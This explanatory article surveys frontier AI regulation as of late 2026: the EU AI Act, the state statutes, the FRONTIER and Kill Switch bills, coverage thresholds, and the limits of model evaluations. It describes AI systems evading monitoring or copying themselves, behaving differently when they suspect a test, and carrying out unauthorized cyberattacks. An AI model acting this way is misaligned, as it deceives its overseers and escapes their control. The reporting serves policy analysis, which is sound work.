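# Regulating frontier AI: the options, the guardrails lawmakers have proposed, and the case for public funding of guardrail research

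## Frontier AI and the rules that exist in December 2026

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, bills and agreements through which governments try to limit the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of early December 2026, few of these are binding. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's frontier AI statute took effect in January 2026. New York's statute takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed one whose audit duty begins in 2028. At the federal level, the United States has an executive order, a voluntary accord between the president and six chief executives, and a growing number of bills and drafts in Congress, but no statute.

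Governments took up frontier AI regulation in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, the EU rushed to fit generative models into its AI Act, and governments met for a first AI safety summit. The US federal government has since become more skeptical of regulation and has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier developers, out of concern that rules would slow the industry.

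### How developers build, test and release a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The same model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program or work through a chemistry problem. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American developers. Because the most capable models keep changing and lawmakers want a fixed threshold, most American legislative texts use the amount of computation that went into training. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 in the arithmetic common in training, would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Twenty thousand such chips would need about two months at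 full speed, and longer in practice.

Training begins with a very large body of text. The model predicts the next fragment, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have improved those predictions. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. The developer then trains it further on narrower material: sample answers, ratings of its replies by people or other models, and long tasks such as programming, where software can check whether the result works. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse certain requests. Because a model's abilities come from training and are not programmed line by line, the developer has to test it to find out what it can do.

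The weights are, for practical purposes, the model. They are stored as computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's monitoring or filters. That person can also weaken the model's refusals with a little more training, at a small fraction of the original cost. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model "open-weight", and publication can't be undone. Others guard their weights closely, and lawmakers remain concerned about theft. California's law calls for large developers to describe their cybersecurity protections for unreleased weights, as Brookings explains in *What is California's AI safety law*, and the FRONTIER Act would make unauthorized access to weights a reportable incident.

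Before release, developers run evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. A test might consist of expert virology questions or an isolated computer network that the model has to break into. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards. This work produces two kinds of document. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, defines a frontier safety framework as a document describing how a company evaluates and addresses catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, and a model card as a document that accompanies the release of a specific model. Developers usually release a model through a website or programming interface and keep the weights on their own servers. They often widen access in steps, starting with selected customers.

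A frontier AI model can pose risks before its release. Developers first use a new model internally to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Testing also carries risk. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced the same day, would cover only systems that a company offers to others.

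### The harms the proposals aim at

Most American legal texts on frontier AI center on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines this as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will materially contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion or more in property damage, in a single incident. The bill counts only harm that comes about in certain ways.

One is weapons assistance, in which a model gives someone help that is "not otherwise publicly available" to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The worry is that a model could supply the skill to someone who already has the intent. A model that only repeats public information falls outside the definition, so any dispute under such a law would depend on how much the model added.

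The definition covers cyberattacks both as weapons that a model helps a person build and as attacks that the model carries out itself, without meaningful human oversight. The clause on attacks by the model itself also covers autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft. This wording matters more than it did a few years ago because developers now sell agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with access to software, accounts and the internet.

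Loss of control means that a model evades the control of its developer or user. It might switch off the software that monitors it, or copy itself to a machine its developer does not run. Unlike weapons assistance, this can happen without a malicious user, so it is harder to address by screening customers.

California's statute uses a similar idea. Brookings gives the examples of a model that produces novel biological weapon designs, one that orchestrates attacks on power grids or financial systems, and one that carries out harmful actions at scale on its own.

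The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Frontier models have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The evidence on mass-casualty weapons and a lasting loss of control comes mostly from tests and expert judgment. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human level, to Russian roulette. Both are well placed to judge, but there is no record of past events to check their opinions against. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie who has surveyed the American rules, also treats the likelihood and timing of the worst outcomes as uncertain.

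The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out many harms that worry the public, such as job losses, discrimination, scams on individuals and chatbots that harm children. Other bills and existing law deal with those, and the FRONTIER Act would leave in place state laws that protect minors.

### Law, bill, draft and pledge

Journalists often write about AI "rules" and "acts" without saying which ones are binding. These texts fall into four very different kinds.

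Once a law is in force, a court or regulator can punish the companies it covers for breaking it, but a law can take effect long after it is enacted. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed their bill before a bipartisan House draft on AI came out in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The yearly audits that Illinois requires start in 2028.

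An introduced bill has no legal force. It still needs committee approval, a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Committee approval does not guarantee a floor vote. Eleven other AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

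Drafts and outlines come even earlier. Members of Congress publish a discussion draft of proposed statutory language so that companies and advocates can comment before the members file a bill. An outline or section-by-section summary describes language that may not be public yet. The FRONTIER Act started as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte (a California Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Massachusetts Democrat) released on June 4.

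The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six chief executives signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary and not legally binding. It mainly concerns measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no fine. Voluntary practices can still become law. Several developers published safety frameworks before any statute required one, and California now requires large developers to do so.

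The June 2026 executive order fits none of these neatly. A president can direct federal agencies by order but cannot create new duties for private companies without a statute. FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that the order asks developers for early access to their models, so for companies it works much like a request.

| Name | Author | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Purpose |
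|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Union | Adopted 2024 | In force; model duties apply since August 2025 | Documentation duties, plus risk management for the most capable models |
| California SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | State Sen. Scott Wiener | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
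| New York RAISE Act | Assemblymember Alex Bores, State Sen. Andrew Gounardes | Signed December 2025 | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | Safety and reporting duties for large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois General Assembly | 2026 | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Yearly independent compliance audits |
| Executive order on AI and cybersecurity | President Trump | June 2, 2026 | In effect; directs agencies | Early government access to new models |
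| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump and six chief executives | September 2026 | Voluntary | Company self-policing with internal and external auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | July 23, 2026 | Introduced; in committee | Transparency, audits, incident reports and emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Trahan | November 19, 2026 | Summary only; no bill text | As above, with stronger state laws left standing |
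| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | July 23, 2026 | Introduced; in committee | Developers must be able to shut systems down |
| SAFE AI Act (House) | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Outline November 19, draft December 2, 2026 | Discussion draft | Federal safety requirements for frontier models |
| SAFE AI Act (Senate) | Sen. Mark Warner | July 2026 | Proposal within a policy framework | Testing and verification of models, led by a federal standards institute |
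| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders, Rep. Greg Casar | September 2026 | Introduced in both chambers | Bar superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |

Two unrelated proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, included his in a wide-ranging framework that he released in July. That act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead a process for testing and verifying models, and would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The House proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. Its three sponsors presented it as forthcoming legislation on November 19, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy,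 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They released draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act now exists in two versions. H.R. 9925, announced in July, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026) and is still the only version with legal text. In November, Trahan published a summary of a rewrite. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

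### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and take control in January. Lau and colleagues give margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Their majorities will let Democrats decide which bills get hearings and votes, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans there. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so even if no Democrat defects, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

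Trump's resistance therefore matters a great deal. He has encouraged "self-policing", and Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House was skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. His administration has also opposed legislation from his own party, writing to the Utah Senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican legislator's frontier AI bill. The bill had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

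His position leaves some room for regulation. The Associated Press notes that the Accord opened the door to future regulation, and in March the White House asked Congress to legislate on child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and public education about AI. That list did not include catastrophic risk, so the White House could still oppose the central provisions of a Democratic frontier safety bill that otherwise followed its framework closely.

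The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would all need to be reintroduced under new numbers, and their sponsors could change the text when they refile. The deadline does not affect discussion drafts, which have not been filed. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants his bill passed before the deadline. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package. By the end of November, the committee with the most say instead had Trahan's rewrite to consider, which still had no bill text.

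The public favors some kind of action. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combines concerns about electricity bills, local building disputes and runaway AI, so it is weak evidence that voters want any particular frontier safety rule. A September AP-NORC poll, in which 64 percent of Americans said AI has developed "too fast", is more relevant.

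Democrats have not settled on a bill or on who should write one. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and incoming committee chairs have reportedly lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. States may act sooner, since Democrats flipped six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states.

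## Which models and companies the rules cover

A law on frontier AI has to separate a few developers from the many thousands of companies that build or use AI. Lawmakers can base the distinction on the amount of computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue or spending, or the model's capabilities. Most current laws and proposals combine two of these tests, but they differ enough that a company can be covered by one and not another.

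### Why lawmakers count computation

Capability is the most direct test, since lawmakers are worried about dangerous models. The EU AI Act starts with this test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. But a model's capabilities can only be found by testing it after training, so a developer could not tell before training whether the law applied, and it would have some reason not to test thoroughly.

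Training compute is much easier to measure. A developer has to reserve chips before training starts, so it knows the approximate figure early, and its records show the total at the end. Compute is linked to capability by scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more training compute and data. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute thresholds as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and as a way to pick out models that deserve closer attention.

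*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) is more cautious. Capabilities are an imperfect guide to risk, and compute is an even less direct one. The paper supports using compute to choose which models get more scrutiny, but opposes using it to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. This seems right, and the main texts mostly work this way. Crossing the compute threshold brings duties to test or report, but does not by itself stop a release.

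The EU presumes that a model is highly capable if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, unless its developer can show otherwise. A model trained with less compute can still qualify based on its abilities.

A company's revenue and spending are weak indicators of how dangerous its models are. Lawmakers use them to spare companies that could not afford compliance and to put the heaviest duties on those with the largest research programs.

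### The figures in each text

When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, the largest models had taken between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train, so the EU threshold was at the frontier. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶, more than any model then in existence had used. American legislators have kept the higher number in the California, New York and Illinois statutes and in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, according to a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum.

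The state laws add a revenue threshold for their heavier duties. The June draft also had one, set at $500 million a year, which Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expected to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

The July bill changed the test. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". Two higher tiers depend on the developer's finances over the preceding 36 months, counted together with its affiliates:

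- A large frontier developer had gross revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had gross revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. A developer's status can change monthly because the 36 months run back from the first day of each calendar month. All of a company's revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI, but only its spending on AI counts. That spending includes security and evaluation as well as training, however the company accounts for it.

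Fifty million dollars over three years is only about $17 million a year. The July bill, H.R. 9925, has a much weaker revenue test than the June draft and a demanding spending test. A lab that spends heavily before it has many customers would count as large under the bill but might have avoided the June draft's main duties. Trahan could change these figures when she turns her November summary into legal text.

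The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices, as the Secretary of Homeland Security determines them. Because the test uses cloud prices, a company with its own data centers cannot avoid coverage by citing low internal costs. The Act applies only if the company also offers the system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

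As chips get cheaper, a model needs more computation to reach a threshold set in dollars. If 2 × 10²⁶ operations cost $300 million, $100 million buys about 6.7 × 10²⁵. If cloud prices halve, it buys 1.3 × 10²⁶, and the law no longer covers some models even though they are no safer.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress, building on a framework it published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that framework would cover a company only if it trains very large models and has either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires both revenue and spending.

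### One company under seven texts

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which cost $300 million at cloud prices. It sells access in the United States and Europe. For the past three years, it has earned $400 million a year, all from this model, and spent $2 billion a year on AI research and development.

| Text | Status | What the company has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
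| EU AI Act | In force | 20 times the 10²⁵ figure | Covered; presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | In force | Twice the 10²⁶ figure; revenue below $500 million a year | Covered as a frontier developer, but not as a large one |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Same as California | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bill | $1.2 billion revenue and $6 billion AI spending over 36 months | Large frontier developer, but not very large |
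| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | $300 million in compute; $400 million in yearly revenue from the system | Outside, because of revenue |
| Anthropic's proposal | Private draft | Revenue below $500 million; research spending above $1 billion | Covered, because of spending |

The company would need another $100 million in yearly revenue to fall under the AI Kill Switch Act. To count as very large under the FRONTIER Act, it would need to more than quadruple its revenue and raise its spending by two thirds, though none of these changes would make its model more dangerous.

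The EU bases its heavier duties on the model alone, so the company in this example gets the same treatment there as Google. Every American text except Anthropic's, which has only one size test, would either treat Google more strictly or leave the smaller company out.

### How many models cross the line

In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported no known model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By April, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cited estimates that two publicly available models exceeded that threshold and about 30 exceeded 10²⁵. It also forecast how many models would exceed such thresholds through the end of 2028.

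Kumar and Manning start from the world's total AI compute, which they project to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that developers will use 40 percent of it to train models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent for those released in 2027 and 2028. Then they divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023 the shares were fairly stable, with most of the compute going to the largest models. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for 90 percent of the total. Kumar and Manning assume this pattern will continue, and run the projection many times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

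The median forecast is that 165 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306. For 10²⁶ operations, the median is 81 and the 90 percent interval is 45 to 148. The number of models added is forecast to grow each year.

I would treat these figures as rough, because the forecast relies on data that end in 2023 and on a database of notable models that misses many of the smaller ones. Some models above a threshold also fall outside the corresponding law. The EU, for example, would not regulate a model available only in China. The forecast also counts models rather than companies, and one developer may release several. Still, the upward trend is clear enough, and a threshold that covered no models in 2024 could cover dozens by 2028 even if the law doesn't change.

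Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It captures a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with an interval of 6 to 35, and a regulator could plan its staffing around that number. But a model able to help build a weapon would no longer be covered once rivals had trained much larger ones, even though it could help just as much as before. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may keep secret.

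### Where compute thresholds fail

Training methods improve, so a given level of ability takes less computation over time. If the amount needed halved every year, to use an illustrative rate, a model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 4 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would be just as capable but well under the American threshold.

A law that counted only the main training run would also miss later training on narrower material (fine-tuning) and on scored tasks (reinforcement learning). The FRONTIER Act counts this training too, so a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its main run and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold.

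The bill's wording is less clear when one company builds on another's model. If a startup takes an open-weight model that another company trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own, it appears to have trained a frontier model, although it supplied less than a fifth of the compute. If the original model was already above 10²⁶, it is unclear how much fine-tuning would make the startup a frontier developer. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification", which might settle some of this. Startups would at least stay in the lowest tier unless they met the financial tests.

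Developers can also train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation, which gives the smaller model much of the stronger one's skill for a fraction of the compute. The FRONTIER Act's definition adds up the computation behind successive modifications of one model, but a distilled model is usually a new model, and the definition does not mention the training of the model it learned from. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations of its own would be below the American threshold but above the EU's.

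A compute threshold can cover a model that its developer keeps in-house, but only if the rest of the law allows it. The FRONTIER Act covers such models from the start of training. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes them. Its revenue test would also exclude a model during its first calendar year on sale if regulators treat each new model as a new system, because the model would have had no revenue the year before.

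### Covering the company instead of the model

A company-based law would apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research, and the law's duties would cover everything that developer builds, including small distilled models and systems it never sells. A developer that trained models more efficiently would still be covered if it spent the savings on more research. Spending also appears in a company's accounts, though the company and the regulator could disagree about what counts as AI research.

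A company-based law that uses a spending test would miss a small company with a dangerous model, which it might have made by distilling a stronger system or fine-tuning an open-weight one. The law would also cover a large firm whose AI work is harmless, at least until the regulator reviewed that work.

None of the American texts bases its coverage on the company alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's finances affect whether it is covered only if it has trained a model using 10²⁶ operations. The safety framework it must then write applies to each of its frontier models, so even a very large developer could leave out a distilled model below that threshold. Anthropic's proposal also begins with very large models.

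The FRONTIER Act's revenue requirement is harder to defend. A lab that spent $3 billion a year but had less than $50 million in revenue would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its models. Anthropic's either-or test would cover it. The requirement may be meant to protect research groups that could not afford audits, but a group that spends $1 billion on AI over three years can afford one.

### Thresholds that only go up

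The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, raise but not lower the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review whether an increase was warranted and publish the answer. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

There is a reasonable case for this. It stops an agency from extending federal duties and daily fines to smaller companies without a vote in Congress, and companies below the threshold can expect to stay there unless they grow. Training costs also fall over time. If Kumar and Manning are roughly right about the growth in models above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold will eventually cover developers far behind the frontier, and the natural correction will be to raise it. Inflation has the same effect on the dollar thresholds.

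The case against is that models below the compute threshold can become more capable too. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set the figures so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute figure, which the Under Secretary could not do. If models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations were found to have become dangerous, covering them would require new legislation.

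Other texts are more flexible. The EU's AI Office can raise or lower its figure (Kumar and Manning). The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security update its definitions every year, weighing the burden on small businesses against national security and considering what the systems can do and how companies share their weights.

On balance, the one-way rule makes sense for the dollar figures but much less for compute. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the compute figure only for companies that already meet the spending test. Small developers would stay protected, and the largest could not exempt a dangerous model by training it more efficiently. Like any rule based on company size, this would still miss a small company with a copy of a dangerous model.

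## Why controls are hard to specify in law

Deciding which companies a law covers is easier than specifying what they must do. A regulator can enforce a requirement only if someone can define it and check it. The requirement "Frontier models must be safe" meets neither condition, because people disagree about what it means and no inspector has a test that would settle whether a given model complies.

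Regulators in other industries have faced milder versions of this problem, and most of their safety rules are prescriptive, performance-based or management-based.

### Prescriptive, performance and management-based rules

A prescriptive rule specifies the measure a company must take. Federal workplace regulations, for example, require the top rail of a guardrail to stand within 3 inches of 42 inches above the floor. The employer knows what to install, and an inspector can check it with just a tape measure. This works because the danger stays the same, so a rail that stopped falls last year will stop them next year.

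A performance standard sets a required result and lets the company choose the method. The maker of an airliner with more than 44 seats has to show that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds through half of the exits. It can meet the standard with better slides, wider doors or a different layout, and everyone can agree on whether the passengers got out in time.

A management-based rule requires a company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. Food regulators often use such rules because factories differ and each company knows its own equipment best. American juice processors must work out where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and keep records for inspectors. The Food and Drug Administration also requires their controls to cut the most dangerous microbes 100,000-fold, so a weak plan can't pass just because the company followed it.

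Most frontier AI rules are management-based. Under the FRONTIER Act (the U.S. House of Representatives bill from July), a large developer would write, publish and comply with its own framework for handling catastrophic risk. The developer would choose the risk thresholds, test the model against them, and decide whether to release it. An outside auditor would report whether the company had substantially complied with its own framework. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the June draft that preceded the bill took the same approach. Developers would publish and follow their own plans, and the Commerce Department could set minimum quality standards.

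The July bill would turn that power into a duty by giving the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. These could become the equivalent of the juice rule's 100,000-fold reduction, but the bill lists only the topics they must address and sets no level of safety that a framework must reach. Its paperwork requirements are much more exact, with deadlines in hours and days.

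Legislators have reasons to avoid prescriptive rules and performance standards. A prescriptive rule would have to name a technique, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, and developers change their techniques far more often than Congress changes statutes. A performance standard might forbid any model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. That goal is clear enough, but there is no test for it comparable to the 90-second evacuation drill for aircraft.

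The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to a performance standard, since it would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. A regulator could ask for a demonstration, but shutting down a system that was running where it was supposed to would provide little evidence that the company could shut down one that had copied itself to someone else's computers.

The House's draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The same piece ranks the revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards, as the least prescriptive of the three leading bills. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and someone would still have to write the standards.

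### The FRONTIER Act's risk-benefit test

The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains one general standard. Licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

The natural way to apply this test is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of the disaster is below 2 percent, because the expected loss is then less than $20 billion. At 1 percent the expected loss is $10 billion, and at 3 percent it is $30 billion.

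A verifier could usually tell a 1 percent risk of disaster from a 3 percent risk after watching about 300 similar releases, because it would expect three disasters in one case and nine in the other. Nobody has such a record. Baker Botts points out that, going by the incident reports leading developers have disclosed, no AI incident has yet caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about a new model. Thirty releases in a row would pass without a disaster about 74 percent of the time if each carried a 1 percent risk, and about 40 percent of the time at 3 percent. The next model will also be more capable than the previous thirty.

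The verifier would have to build the estimate from parts instead. For a biological attack, the parts might be the chances that a capable group tries, that the model gives it decisive help, that the safeguards fail, and that the authorities don't notice. If each of these could be off by a factor of two in either direction, their product could be off by a factor of 16. With an estimate of 1 percent, the true risk could be anywhere from about 0.06 percent to 16 percent.

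Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have trials that show how many patients improved and how many had side effects. AI developers have trouble answering much narrower questions than the one in the bill. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model without having established that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule out through testing that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The precaution was reasonable, but the evidence was far from supporting a percentage.

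Besides the probability, the bill leaves open which benefits count and over what period, and how large a disaster to assume. Reasonable people could choose very different values.

| Assumption | Benefits | Size of the disaster | Highest probability that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $20 billion | $1 trillion | 2 percent |
| Only benefits that existing models can't already provide | $2 billion | $1 trillion | 0.2 percent |
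| A smaller worst case | $20 billion | $200 billion | 10 percent |
| The smallest property loss the bill treats as catastrophic | $20 billion | $1 billion | Passes even if the disaster is certain |

As the last row shows, the test, read literally, would accept a model that was sure to cause a billion-dollar disaster as long as its benefits were large enough. The same goes for deaths if a verifier converts them into money. At about $13 million a life, close to what the Department of Transportation uses in its cost-benefit analyses, 50 deaths come to $650 million. The bill does not require this conversion, and most people would find the result absurd. But a verifier who refused to do it would need another way to compare lives with revenue, and the bill does not provide one.

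The test also leaves out who gains and who loses. The developer and its customers receive most of the benefits, while the victims of a pandemic or a power failure may never have used the model. Since the definition of catastrophic risk covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, the test would also exclude a danger that nobody had thought of.

Anthropic's private draft bill avoids some of this difficulty because nobody would have to estimate a model's benefits. As Baker Botts describes it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. But that scale covers only how bad the harm must be, so a judge would still have to decide how likely it must be.

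### What tests can't yet measure

All of these approaches rely on evaluations. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed each provision of OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law and found that its main requirements depended on methods that did not exist. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better ones). Khan also finds no agreed evaluation methods for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even though developers have been testing for these risks for years.

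One reason is that models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with a human baseline of 0.92.

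Recognizing a test can also change what a model does. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding information its user needed. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but some of that improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. The trained model said more often that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that it behaved worse when it did not think it was.

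Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars ran clean in laboratory tests but polluted more on the road. Engineers had written software to make the cars do this, so there was code for investigators to find. A language model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and researchers cannot reliably detect this by examining the model's weights. Testing models in realistic conditions helps, as road tests did for cars, but sufficiently realistic tests become harder to build as models get better at recognizing them.

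The Hugging Face breach raises the reverse problem. The OpenAI test behind it had prompted models to pursue advanced exploitation, according to Broadband Breakfast, so when they broke into an outside company they were doing something close to what they had been told to do. It is hard to know from this how the same models would behave on an ordinary task. The FRONTIER Act would count a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident only if it happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the AI Kill Switch Act has its own exemption for testing. Applying these provisions would require someone to decide where a test ends.

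Tests also become too easy as models improve. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges taken from professional competitions, came out in August 2024, when the best model solved 17.5 percent of them without help. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated its cyber evaluations, including Cybench. Once every strong model gets nearly full marks, a test can no longer show which one is more dangerous or by how much. If Congress had written a Cybench score into law in 2024, it would have needed to amend the law within eighteen months.

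The FRONTIER Act seems to have been written with this problem in mind. A company applying to be a verifier would have to explain how it will keep its benchmarks and methods current as models change, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke its license if technology made those methods obsolete. This makes verifiers responsible for keeping up, but it does not guarantee that better tests will exist for them to use.

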